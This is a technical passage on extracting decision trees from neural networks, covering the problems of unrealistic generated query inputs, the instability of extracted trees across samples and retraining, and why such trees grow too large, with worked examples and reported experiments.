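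A language model can also act as the learner. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra queried clinical models and wrote formulas that matched the models' outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas fitted by an analyst.

If the network's weights are available, one can build an exact tree without queries. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, do this for networks whose units compute piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments. Each combination of segments reduces the network to a weighted sum, and the tree's tests determine which combination applies to an input. The tree computes the same function as the network, but each test involves many features at once, and the researchers acknowledge that the tree may be too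 complex to understand. They use it to calculate how much each feature matters, not as an explanation for people to read. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) also uses the weights, and gives an efficient algorithm for recovering an explicit decision tree from a network that has implicitly learned one.

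## When the generated inputs do not resemble real ones

Training fits a network's outputs to the training examples but does not constrain its outputs in the same way on inputs unlike them, so two networks can agree on every real case and disagree on almost all other inputs. A symbolic learner that queries the network on such inputs records whatever it happens to output, and a size-limited decision tree may use many of its nodes to describe those outputs.

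### Nodes spent on impossible cases

Suppose a data set has 20 yes-or-no features that form ten pairs, and the two features in a pair are always equal. One might record whether an applicant has a mortgage and the other whether the applicant makes mortgage payments. Each feature is true half the time. A generator that draws every feature separately gets each frequency right, but the two values in a pair match only half the time. All ten pairs match with probability

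(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so 10,000 queries contain about ten applicants who could exist. A tree could be wrong about every one of them and still agree with the network on 99.9% of the generated inputs.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) states that if d hidden quantities determine n features, real data satisfy n − d constraints, and inputs spliced together from different rows generally break them. Here ten hidden facts determine 20 features, so there are ten such constraints.

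For example, suppose a network's answer depends on a single pair of features that always match in real applicants. In the training data, applicants for whom both features are true repay and the rest default, so one test on the first feature describes the network for every real applicant. The network's answer when only one feature is true depends on how training happened to divide the weight between them. If it predicts repayment when either is true, the one-test tree has a fidelity of only 75% on the generated inputs, and the learner adds a second node that affects only applicants who cannot exist. If the answers for mismatched pairs also depended on the other 18 features, the tree could reach its size limit without describing anything else.

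TREPAN's rule for choosing the next leaf can make this worse, because it estimates a leaf's reach from training rows and query instances together. A leaf full of impossible applicants gets a high priority if the generator produces them often. Re-estimating the distributions corrects the pairs that the tree has already split on. Where the first feature of a pair is true, the second is true in every training row, so it is also true in every new draw. But even at a node below splits on five different pairs, only one generated applicant in 32 is possible.

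The network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be accidental or deliberate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example of accidental behaviour, an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a deliberate case, in which Slack and colleagues worked with models that base their decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background. They changed only what these models did on unrealistic inputs, and the resulting Shapley values (scores for each feature's contribution to a prediction) gave the sensitive feature no weight. A tree fitted mostly to unrealistic inputs would be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

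### Craven's tests on six tasks

Craven measured how much TREPAN's choice of inputs matters by changing it and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone. The tests used the six classification tasks described earlier. Trees grew to at most 31 internal nodes, and after each new node Craven measured fidelity on real examples that the learner had not seen. One variant drew inputs uniformly, and another used only the relabelled training rows. Compared with ordinary TREPAN, they did as follows:

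| Task | Examples | Features | Uniform sampling | No query instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 64 | No clear loss | Little difference |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |
| Word stress | 5,438 | 7 | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | No clear loss | Clearly worse |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 23 | Much worse | Considerably better |
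| Voting | 435 | 15 | No clear loss | Little difference |

Uniform sampling did the most damage on the telephone task, where Craven found that TREPAN was refining the tree in regions with hardly any data. It may have done little harm on promoters because each feature is one of four DNA letters, and an even mix is probably fairly close to their real frequencies.

The heart and promoter tasks show why a learner needs generated inputs. They have only a few hundred training rows, so the trees fitted every row before they reached 31 nodes, and their fidelity often fell as they grew. The protein-coding training sets, by contrast, have about 15,000 rows. That is more than the 10,000 examples TREPAN required at each node, so it generates no inputs until it has split the data at least once.

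On the telephone task, TREPAN did better without its generated query instances. Craven explains that many features in this data set depend on one another in known ways, and a generator drawing each feature separately does not reproduce these dependencies. With about 2,400 training rows, roughly three quarters of the examples at the top of the tree were generated, and after five even splits that share would be over 99%.

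A third variant estimated the feature distributions once, from all the training data, instead of re-estimating them for individual nodes. Its results were almost the same as ordinary TREPAN's on all six tasks. This casts some doubt on Craven's explanation of the telephone result, because re-estimation should have restored some of the missing dependencies. Perhaps it restored too few, as in the example with ten pairs. Craven did not try a generator that reproduces the dependencies, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

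### The case for unrealistic inputs

Realistic inputs cannot reveal everything about a network. In the example with ten pairs, a network that uses only the first feature of each pair and one that uses only the second give the same answers for all real applicants. Only an input that breaks the usual link between paired features can distinguish the two networks. The difference matters if the bank starts lending to people whose parents make their mortgage payments. A tree built from past applicants cannot show which feature the network will use for them. The same concern applied to the cart-pole controller, because position and velocity had varied together in its simulations.

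Uniform sampling suits someone who wants to know what the network computes over the whole range of inputs. It is a poor way to prepare for any particular change, because on average it breaks five of the ten pairs at once, whereas the bank's new policy breaks one. A better approach is to take real applicants and change only the feature the policy affects. Craven's elevator tests followed this principle, since the simulator produced new traffic patterns in the same building and every state in them could really occur.

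The study by Liu and Yang also suggests that constructed inputs need not reduce fidelity on real ones. GPT-6 Astra received no patient records, only the clinical models' predictions for patients it had made up, yet its formulas closely matched the models on the real patients in the test set. The match was weakest for neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941, but this was still higher than the 0.925 of the analyst's formulas, which were fitted to the models' predictions for real patients.

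The language model had two advantages over a generator that draws features separately. Its instructions described how the inputs were coded, including that a fully alert patient is neither drowsy nor unconscious, so the model could avoid many impossible combinations. Its formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. A long formula can include terms that describe unrealistic inputs and still have other terms that describe real ones.

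Arzamasov and colleagues' comparison of generators supports this second explanation. Almost all the generators they tried made trees more accurate when the trees could grow with few restrictions, including several generators that harmed trees of limited or tuned size. Unrealistic inputs therefore harm small trees most, which are the ones people can read.

The made-up patients may also have made the language model's reports of faults in the clinical models less reliable. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and for 164 of them (15%) they could not find the fault in the models. They suggest that these faults may occur only for the patients that the language model constructed, or not at all.

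The right inputs thus depend on the question:

| Question | Inputs for querying and testing |
|---|---|
| How does the network treat the cases it now receives? | Real cases, or close imitations |
| What will it do after a particular change? | Cases that could occur after that change |
| Which of two linked features does it use? | Real cases with that link broken |
| What does it compute over the whole range of inputs? | Uniform samples |

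### Fitting on some inputs and testing on others

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, names the two distributions involved. The simpler model learns from inputs in the fitting distribution, and people want it to agree with the original on inputs in the evaluation distribution. The study concerns local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one input, but the distinction applies equally to a tree that describes a whole network.

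For models that output probabilities, Burger measures disagreement as

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

where f is the original model, g is the surrogate and X is drawn from the evaluation distribution. If the inputs are divided into regions A₁, A₂ and so on, this becomes

D(g, f) = Σₖ Pr[Aₖ] Dₖ(g, f)

where Dₖ is the disagreement within region Aₖ. A region that receives few inputs hardly affects the total, however bad the match is there.

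To see how much this can hide, Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 points at which it was undecided. Around each point, the program fitted a logistic regression to the network's answers on 3,000 random inputs, then tested it on another 4,500:

| Distance from the chosen point | Share of test inputs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
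| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogate's overall disagreement rate is half its rate near the point it was meant to explain. The same averaging applies to an extracted tree. If 4% of the generated inputs resemble real cases, the tree's fidelity on generated inputs depends almost entirely on the other 96%.

A second experiment compared two ways of adding noise to real rows, one that treats the features as independent and one that preserves their correlations. Burger counted a generated row as unusual if it lay further from the training data than 90% of real rows do. In a breast-cancer data set, where the radius and perimeter of the cells are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise produced unusual rows 66.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both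 figures were about 7%. The harm from drawing features separately therefore varies between data sets, depending on how strongly their features are correlated.

Noise that preserves the correlations between features can still produce impossible rows. On census records with five numerical features, 72.9% of the rows with independent noise broke a physical limit, as did 73.2% of those with correlated noise. Most of these rows had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss, which are recorded separately and cannot fall below zero. For a person with neither, noise makes each amount negative half the time, so at least one is negative with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 75%. Rows resampled from real records close to the chosen person broke no limits.

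The last experiment asked whether the choice of inputs changes the explanation. The original model was a random forest that used six features from the census data. The surrogates came from LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's answers on altered copies of the input. Burger kept LIME's fitting procedure but varied the inputs, and compared the results for 250 people:

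| Inputs for fitting | Unusual rows | Disagreement on real people | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby real records | 4.2% | 0.0064 | – |
| A second draw of nearby records | 4.2% | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Nearby records, every column shuffled | 4.8% | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own generator | 35.9% | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

The last column shows how often the feature with the largest weight differed from the one in the first row. LIME's own generator gave by far the worst match to the forest on real people. It differs from the other generators in several ways, including how widely its inputs are spread, so Burger does not attribute the result to any single difference.

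Shuffling the records breaks the relations between features. It changed the top feature for a fifth of the people but barely affected fidelity on real cases, so high fidelity there does not guarantee that the generated inputs have left the explanation unchanged. The shuffling was also a mild test, because the records were already similar to one another and mixing their values produced few unusual rows.

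### Warning signs

Some problems are visible in the tree itself, such as a path that requires an applicant to be under 20 and have 25 years of work experience. Running real rows through the tree and counting how many reach each leaf reveals less obvious cases. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen real rows reaches a leaf, one can be 95% confident that the leaf receives less than about 0.3% of real cases. One such leaf may describe a rare but important group. If half the leaves are empty, the tree largely describes unrealistic inputs that the generator produced.

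The generator can also be tested before building a tree, by training a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated rows to tell them apart and measuring its accuracy on unseen rows. An accuracy near 50% is a good sign, while one near 100% means that the generator fails to reproduce some pattern in the real data. The classifier must be able to detect combinations of features. In the example with ten pairs, each feature alone has exactly the right frequency, so comparing features one at a time reveals no problem. A greedy decision tree can also miss the problem, because splitting on either member of a pair alone gives no gain. Yet the rule "generated if any pair is unequal" catches 99.9% of the generated rows and no real ones.

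Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, used a statistical test to check whether the texts LIME generates resemble real ones. LIME alters a text by removing words at random. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared the altered versions with the most similar real posts using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two samples' average values for any function in a given family. With samples of 20, the test detected a difference between altered and real posts in all 717 cases. When they applied the same test to the original model's scores for the two groups, the scores differed significantly in 515 cases with samples of 20 and in all 717 with samples of 200.

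A statistically significant difference may be small, because any test will detect trivial differences if the samples are big enough. The comparison of scores is the more useful of the two, since the learner is harmed only through the labels it receives. The surrogates in this study were also poor, and Rahnama and Boström describe their fidelity as not much better than random.

The most direct sign of this problem is a tree that matches the network well on generated inputs but badly on real ones, for example with 97% fidelity on the first and 85% on the second. Such a tree has learned to imitate the network on the wrong inputs. Checking for this gap requires only held-out real rows and the network's predictions for them, but not every evaluation does so. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores its local explanations on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius of the case. Bouyahia and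 Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, likewise define fidelity as agreement on altered copies of the input. This is defensible if the explanation is meant to describe the network's behavior on those copies, but the score doesn't measure how well the surrogate fits real cases.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to collect more real inputs. In experiments by Arzamasov and colleagues, unlabelled real cases tended to produce more accurate models than cases made by adding noise to whole rows, one of the better generators. Rahnama and Boström suggest that LIME should sample real cases near the one it explains instead of altering that case.

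If real inputs are scarce, a designer who knows how the features are related can build those relations into the generator. For the ten pairs, the generator only needs to draw one feature from each pair and copy its value to the other. For less rigid relations, Craven proposed a Bayesian network, a model in which the probabilities for each feature can depend on the values of others. This would complicate TREPAN, because restricting one feature in a Bayesian network changes the probabilities of other features, and TREPAN would have to calculate them before each draw.

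Methods that score the importance of features face the same choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that an input's missing features can be filled in from other rows, or from their distribution given the features that are present. The second option keeps the inputs realistic but requires estimating that distribution from the data. The two give the same result only if the features are independent. The estimate can be wrong, so a more elaborate generator needs the same checks as a simple one.

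Another option is to discard generated rows that break a known rule. In the example with ten pairs, getting 10,000 possible applicants would take about ten million draws, which is still practical. However, a filter enforces only the rules someone has thought of, and rows that pass it can still be unrealistic. For example, removing every row with a negative amount from Burger's noisy census records would leave only people with both a capital gain and a capital loss, although most real people have neither.

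The tree can also be pruned after it is built. If no real row reaches a split, replacing that split with a leaf makes the tree smaller without changing its fidelity on real rows. The freed nodes can then be used in parts of the tree that real rows reach. This would be a mistake if the purpose is to prepare for changed conditions, because real rows may later reach the branches that are empty today.

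Sometimes it is better to generate no inputs, as the telephone task showed. It takes little effort to build one tree with generated inputs and one without, and keep the one that agrees better with the network on held-out real rows. A fair estimate of the chosen tree's fidelity then requires a separate set of real rows that was not used to choose it.

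## How many labelled examples a stable tree needs

Two runs of the same extractor on the same network can return different trees because each run draws its own random sample of inputs, even if both draw from the same distribution. The trees often match the network equally well. Labelling more inputs can reduce the difference between trees, but a stable tree may need far more than the 1,000 to 10,000 examples per node that Craven used.

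### Near-ties between tests

A greedy learner picks the test with the highest gain in its sample. If two tests have almost the same true gain, which one it picks depends on the sample.

In the loan example, suppose that half the applicants with a steady income own a home, 45% have repaid an earlier loan and 45% are in debt, and that these facts are independent. The network predicts repayment for those who meet at least two of the three conditions. At this node a test on home ownership has a Gini gain of 0.1275, while the tests on earlier loans and debt each have a gain of 0.1238. A learner with unlimited queries would always choose home ownership. In a finite sample, the earlier loan can come out ahead of it:

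| Examples at the node | Chance that the earlier loan beats home ownership |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | Under 0.001% |

Suppose the tree has room for only one more split. With a split on home ownership, it matches the network for 75.3% of applicants with a steady income, and with a split on the earlier loan, it matches for 74.8%. The two trees are almost equally faithful to the network, but they make opposite predictions for half of these applicants.

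In a larger tree, an early difference affects everything below it. The first test decides which applicants go down each branch, so if that test changes, the learner compares later tests on different groups and may choose different ones. A near-tie close to the bottom affects only a small part of the tree.

### Different trees for the same function

Some of these trees differ in structure but make the same predictions. If the loan tree grows until every leaf is pure, it reproduces the network exactly, whether it tests home ownership or the earlier loan first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). Their simplest example is a tree for "x₁ and x₂", which can test either feature first.

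They detect equivalent trees by collecting the paths that lead to each class and simplifying them into a minimal set of rules. Both complete loan trees reduce to the three rules that Craven listed for the network.

McTavish and colleagues also counted how often this happens among small trees that predict a data set almost as well as the best one. On a data set about rearrests, they found 12,785 such trees on average, but these represented only 2,135 different functions. Across four data sets, the number of functions was between 8% and 20% of the number of trees. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports that 5,497 near-optimal trees for a credit data set gave only 347 different sets of predictions.

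All these trees were fitted to data, not to a network's answers, but the diagrams of two extracted trees can also differ more than their predictions do. Removing trees that duplicate another's predictions still leaves dozens to thousands of near-optimal trees, depending on the data set.

### When instability matters

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distinguish between a tree that replaces the original model and one that explains it. The path through a replacement tree is the real reason for each decision, even if chance helped to shape the tree. But when the original model still makes the decisions, an explanation that changes with the random sample may reflect the sample more than the model.

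The network and both small trees above reject an applicant who has a steady income and no debts, but no home and no earlier loan. One tree rejects the applicant for having no home, and the other for having no loan history. If the bank uses one of the trees to decide, that tree's reason is correct. If the bank uses the network, either a home or a repaid loan would change the outcome, but each tree includes only one of these reasons, and the random sample determines which one the applicant hears.

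The effect on predictions also varies between applicants. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) measures this effect as structural regret, the variance of the predicted probability for one input across the trees that a learner might build. For an applicant with a steady income, a home and an earlier loan, the two small trees estimate the chance of a "repay" answer at 75% and 78%. For one with a home but no earlier loan, the estimates are 75% and 28%. The paper proves that structural regret disappears if the tree's structure stabilises as the sample grows.

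### A test for each split

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker let the extractor generate more examples at a node until a fresh sample would probably lead to the same split. Their test compares the best split in the current sample with a rival. Let D be the observed difference between their Gini gains and n the number of examples. For large n, D approximately follows a normal distribution,

D ~ N(Δ, σ²/n)

where Δ is the true difference and σ² is the variance of one example's contribution to it. The extractor estimates σ² from the sample.

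A fresh sample of the same size would give another difference, D*. Both vary around Δ, so the variance of D* − D is 2σ²/n. Given the observed D, the estimated chance that the fresh sample would favour the rival is therefore

p = Φ(−D√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If p is above the chosen tolerance α, the extractor needs more examples. Let Z_p be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and define Z_α in the same way. As long as D and σ stay about the same, Z_p grows with the square root of n, so the required number is

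n′ = n(Z_α/Z_p)²

Suppose 1,000 examples give p = 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.1. Then Z_p is 0.674 and Z_α is 1.282, so the extractor needs about 3,600 examples. If p were 0.4, it would need about 25,600, and if p were 0.49, about 2.6 million. These are estimates from a random sample, so the extractor repeats the test after adding examples and may have to increase the number of examples several times.

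A node usually has many possible splits. The extractor tests the best one against each rival and adds up the values of p, which gives an upper limit on the chance that any rival would prove better. It soon drops rivals that are clearly worse, and it keeps the list short by considering only thresholds suggested by the original training rows.

In the loan example, σ² is about 0.5 and home ownership has two equally strong rivals, so each may have a p of at most 0.05. The required number of examples is then

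2 × 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.00376² ≈ 190,000

Halving the difference in gain would quadruple this number, and an exact tie would make it infinite. The extractor therefore needs a cap on the number of examples. If it reaches the cap, it uses the split that has the highest measured gain, but that split is not guaranteed to be stable.

### Experiments with the test

All the original models in these experiments were random forests, but the test needs only a model's outputs, so it could be used on a network without changes.

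In the first experiment, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker trained a forest on simulated data with five features and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times. They capped the examples per node at 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000. All 100 runs returned the same tree only with the highest cap. Agreement with the forest was about 95% and did not improve noticeably with a higher cap, so a fidelity score cannot show whether an extractor has used enough examples to produce a stable tree.

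An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016), compared the method with ordinary CART trees fitted to 100,000 or 1,000,000 examples labelled by the forest. The CART trees varied much more, partly because CART had to divide its examples among the branches, while the new method could generate up to that many new examples at every node.

In the most practical test, the forest screened for severe depression by predicting a diagnosis from a patient's answers to 88 questions. With the extracted tree, a patient answers at most five questions, each chosen according to the previous answers, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 examples per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree, although the original data covered only 836 patients.

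Zhou, Zhou and Hooker repeated this on seven other data sets. For comparison, they built trees from a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data, generated once at the top of the tree. Two trees counted as the same only if they used the same features and thresholds throughout:

| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, with the test | Runs that gave the most common tree, with the test |
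|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart rate | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With the fixed sample, almost every run produced a different tree. The test helped on every data set, but by very different amounts. It worked worst on the car data set, which has only six features, so having few features does not guarantee a stable tree.

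### Why reliable splits do not make a reliable tree

These trees have up to five levels of splits, or 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 internal nodes. If a fresh sample leads to the same choice at each node with probability 95%, and the choices are independent, it reproduces the whole tree with probability

0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20

The experiments used a tolerance of 10% per split, for which the same calculation gives only 4%. Every data set did better than that, because many splits have one clearly best candidate, and when the candidates are close, adding up the values of p overstates the risk.

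To reproduce the whole tree 95% of the time, the extractor could divide the 5% tolerance among the 31 nodes, leaving about 0.16% for each. By the formula for n′, each node then needs about 3.2 times as many examples as it would with a 5% tolerance. The number of examples therefore grows fairly slowly as the tolerance tightens, and near-ties account for most of the examples needed.

Counting identical trees is a severe measure, since one changed node near the bottom makes two trees different. The comparison that Bastani and colleagues made with born-again trees is more lenient, because it counts the share of matching nodes. It covered two sample sizes:

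| Sample-size setting | Their extractor | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Born-again trees hardly benefited from the larger sample, because rejection sampling leaves few examples for the deeper nodes. Bastani and colleagues' convergence theorem suggests that their own trees should become more alike as the sample grows, but a third of the nodes still differed after the sample grew tenfold.

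### Comparing whole trees

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, apply the same reasoning to complete models instead of single splits:

1. Generate 100 sets of inputs, have the original model label them, and fit a tree to each.
2. Group the trees that test the same features in the same positions, ignoring their thresholds.
3. Draw a new labelled sample and find the tree in each group that matches the original model best.
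4. Estimate the chance that a fresh sample would prefer another group to the current winner.
5. If this chance is above the tolerance, increase the sample size and start again, up to a maximum of 100,000 examples.

They tested trees with three levels of splits on two medical data sets, again with forests as the original models. The table shows how many of 100 runs gave the most common tree:

| Method | Mammograms | Breast cancer |
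|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction from 1,000 examples | 44 | 11 |
| Test for each split | 80 | 14 |
| Comparison of whole trees | 100 | 94 |

They suggest that the split-by-split test did worse because each of its decisions depends on the earlier ones. The settings also matter. In the 2018 experiments on the breast-cancer data, the same test produced the same tree in 69 of 100 runs, even though those trees were deeper and their thresholds also had to match. That study allowed five times as many examples per node and generated its inputs with a different amount of noise.

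On the breast-cancer data, seven-level trees produced by the whole-tree method were no more stable than those produced by ordinary extraction. The number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth, and many of them match the original model almost equally well, so the method needed more examples than it was practical to generate. Limiting a tree's size therefore makes it easier to reproduce as well as to read.

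A tree can be perfectly stable even when two tests are nearly tied at a split. The most common breast-cancer tree first tests the largest radius among the cell nuclei, and the second most common first tests the largest perimeter. Radius and perimeter are almost interchangeable in real data. With enough examples the extractor consistently selects one, but a reader who sees only that tree will not learn that the other would have done nearly as well. The extractor has already calculated the gains of the alternative tests, so it could list the closest ones beside each split.

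The input distribution can also break ties between candidate trees misleadingly. Zhou, Xu and Hooker's three-level trees became more stable when they drew each feature independently. They explain that independent sampling explores more combinations of features, which makes candidate trees easier to tell apart, but that the trees may differ only on combinations that rarely occur in practice. For example, the two tests above would give different results for a nucleus with a large radius and a small perimeter, but no real nucleus has both.

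### Retraining the network

Querying a network more often shows more precisely what it computes, but cannot remove the differences between that network and another trained for the same task. Zhou, Xu and Hooker distinguish the variation due to generated inputs, which they call Monte Carlo variability, from uncertainty about the original model, which only more training data can reduce.

Suppose the bank retrains the loan network and the weight for being in debt changes from −4 to −6. An applicant with a steady income, a home, an earlier loan and debts now totals 6 + 4 + 4 − 6 − 9 = −1, so the network predicts default instead of repayment. A tree extracted from the new network should be different, because the function has changed.

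This variation matters to a scientist who hopes to learn about the world from the tree, because a pattern that disappears after retraining may be an accident of one training run. Someone who only wants to understand the network now in use can ignore how another run might have turned out.

Retraining a network on the same data can change its behaviour. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only the units temporarily switched off during training, or all three. According to four methods of scoring feature importance, networks with similar accuracy could rely on different features for the same prediction. On the three data sets without images, changing the starting weights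 generally led to the least agreement about the most important features. The study extracted no trees, but its results suggest that trees extracted from equally accurate networks may differ because the networks rely on different features.

Changing each source of variation separately can show which is larger. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. They first retrained the model with the explainer's random seed fixed, then kept the model fixed and changed the seed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the data sets with 392 and 988 rows, and changing the seed caused more on those with about 45,000.

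These proportions may not hold for trees, but the same design would work. For example, one could train five networks and extract five trees from each. If trees from the same network agree at 95% of their nodes and trees from different networks agree at only 50%, generating more inputs will do little to make trees from different networks more alike.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker offer a partial remedy when the trained model is a forest. Because a forest averages trees grown on different parts of the training data, it is possible to estimate how much its predictions would vary with new data. Their extractor can stop splitting a node when the differences between the forest's predictions there are no larger than this variation would explain, whereas TREPAN's purity rule depends only on whether the one trained model's answers agree. In 500 simulated data sets whose true pattern needed a single split,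 the forest-based rule allowed that split in all but three and never allowed another. On the depression data and a set of criminal records, the trees reached their depth limit before the rule stopped them. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker knew of few other kinds of model with the statistical results that the rule requires, and they left open how much the whole tree would change if the forest were trained on new data.

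Another approach is to build the tree from the forest's own splits. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) found that trees built this way used almost the same features each time a different part of the data was left out, while the features in ordinary decision trees varied much more. The two kinds of tree were about equally stable in their predictions. This approach cannot be used on a neural network, which has no splits to copy.

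The training procedure can also be made more stable. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) studied insurance models that companies retrain as new claims arrive. Keeping the training settings fixed between updates, instead of choosing them again each time, was one of the strategies that made two kinds of boosted-tree model substantially more stable with almost no loss of accuracy.

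## Why extracted trees grow too large and what can be done

An ordinary tree learner has to stop once its tree classifies every training example correctly. A learner that queries a network can keep going because it can always get more labeled examples. At any leaf where the network gives mixed answers, more queries will find inputs that the leaf misclassifies, and another split will usually correct some of them. Each split makes the tree slightly more faithful to the network but also slightly harder to read.

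Some of these splits affect only inputs that cannot occur, but trees also grow too large when every input is realistic. This can happen because no small tree matches the network, or because one exists and the learner fails to find it.

### A slanted boundary

Suppose a network approves a loan whenever the applicant's income, x₁, exceeds their spending, x₂. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and all combinations are equally likely, the applicants fill a square, and the network approves those below its diagonal. A test on one feature can only cut the square vertically or horizontally, so a tree has to approximate the diagonal with steps.

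One way is to divide the square into k vertical strips of equal width and cut each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree has 2k leaves. In each strip it is wrong on two small triangles, whose short sides are 1/(2k) long and whose areas are 1/(8k²). Over all the strips, the share of applicants it gets wrong is

k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

A fidelity of 95% therefore takes five strips and 10 leaves, 99% takes 50 leaves, and 99.9% takes 500. No finite tree reaches 100%.

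No other arrangement of single-feature tests does better. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses that rectangle over a width t, the rectangle contains a square of side t that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf assigns one class to the whole rectangle, so it misclassifies an area of at least t²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal, which gives 1/(2L) for L leaves, the same as for the strips. Yet the single slanted test "x₁ − x₂ > 0" reproduces the network exactly.

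More features make the problem much worse. Suppose the network compares one feature with the average of the others. The same construction divides each of the other features into k ranges and makes one cut in every resulting column, so with d features it needs 2k^(d−1) leaves:

| Features | Leaves for 95% fidelity | Leaves for 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 32 | 578 |
| 4 | 54 | 5,488 |

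Halving the error requires halving the width of every range, which multiplies the number of leaves by 2^(d−1), a factor of 8 for four features and 512 for ten. Other layouts can save some leaves, but the number still grows at this rate. A tree often needs fewer leaves on real data, because applicants don't fill the space evenly. If few of them are close to the boundary, a coarse tree may be faithful enough.

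### Fidelity against size

Craven measured fidelity on the six classification tasks as each node was added, up to 31 nodes. On word stress, fidelity rose steadily as the tree grew, so any limit on its size loses some fidelity. The exchange-rate tree's fidelity hardly improved after the first node.

A recent example shows how far the growth can go. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from neural controllers for teams of drones, which move around a grid and exchange messages to capture targets. They fitted each tree with CART to 100,000 recorded decisions:

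| Depth limit | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The last step adds about 2,400 nodes and gains 0.4 percentage points. The gains may level off partly because there are too few examples, since 4,200 leaves receive only about 24 each on average. A learner that generated more inputs for each leaf might have gained more, but with an even larger tree.

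Farooq and Iqbal wanted trees that a program could check for safety, which pushes size up further. They show that if a tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of decisions, the network's chance of an accident over H steps is at most the tree's chance plus Hε. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, the added term is 4.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The tree's own collision probability was 0.3%, so proving from this bound that the network's stays below 1% would require disagreement of at most 0.0035%. They instead ran the neural controllers in simulation, where the collision probability was 0.2%.

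### Choosing a size

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of nodes. Craven's limit of 31 is the size of a complete tree with five levels of tests. The number is convenient, but it is not based on measurements of how large a tree people can read.

Craven compared TREPAN, which expands the most promising leaf first, with a version that adds a whole level at a time, giving trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes. The two versions had about the same fidelity on all six tasks. The main benefit of TREPAN's order is therefore finer control over tree size, because it can stop at ten nodes while the other version goes straight from seven to fifteen.

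TREPAN can also choose the tree's size by fidelity on held-out rows, but this may be very noisy. Craven held out 10% of each training set, about 27 patients for heart disease, so one patient changes the measured fidelity by almost four percentage points. More held-out inputs would make the measurement more reliable but would also favour larger trees, since even a tiny improvement would show up. For the slanted boundary, a large enough held-out sample would always favour more leaves.

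Someone therefore has to decide how much fidelity an extra leaf must add to be worth reading. The objective that Vidal and Ferry give for surrogate models expresses this as a price λ on complexity. For the slanted boundary, the learner would minimise

1/(2L) + λL

and the best number of leaves is L = 1/√(2λ). A price of half a percentage point per leaf gives 10 leaves, and a price of 0.02 points gives 50. The formula cannot say which price is right, because that depends on who will read the tree and why.

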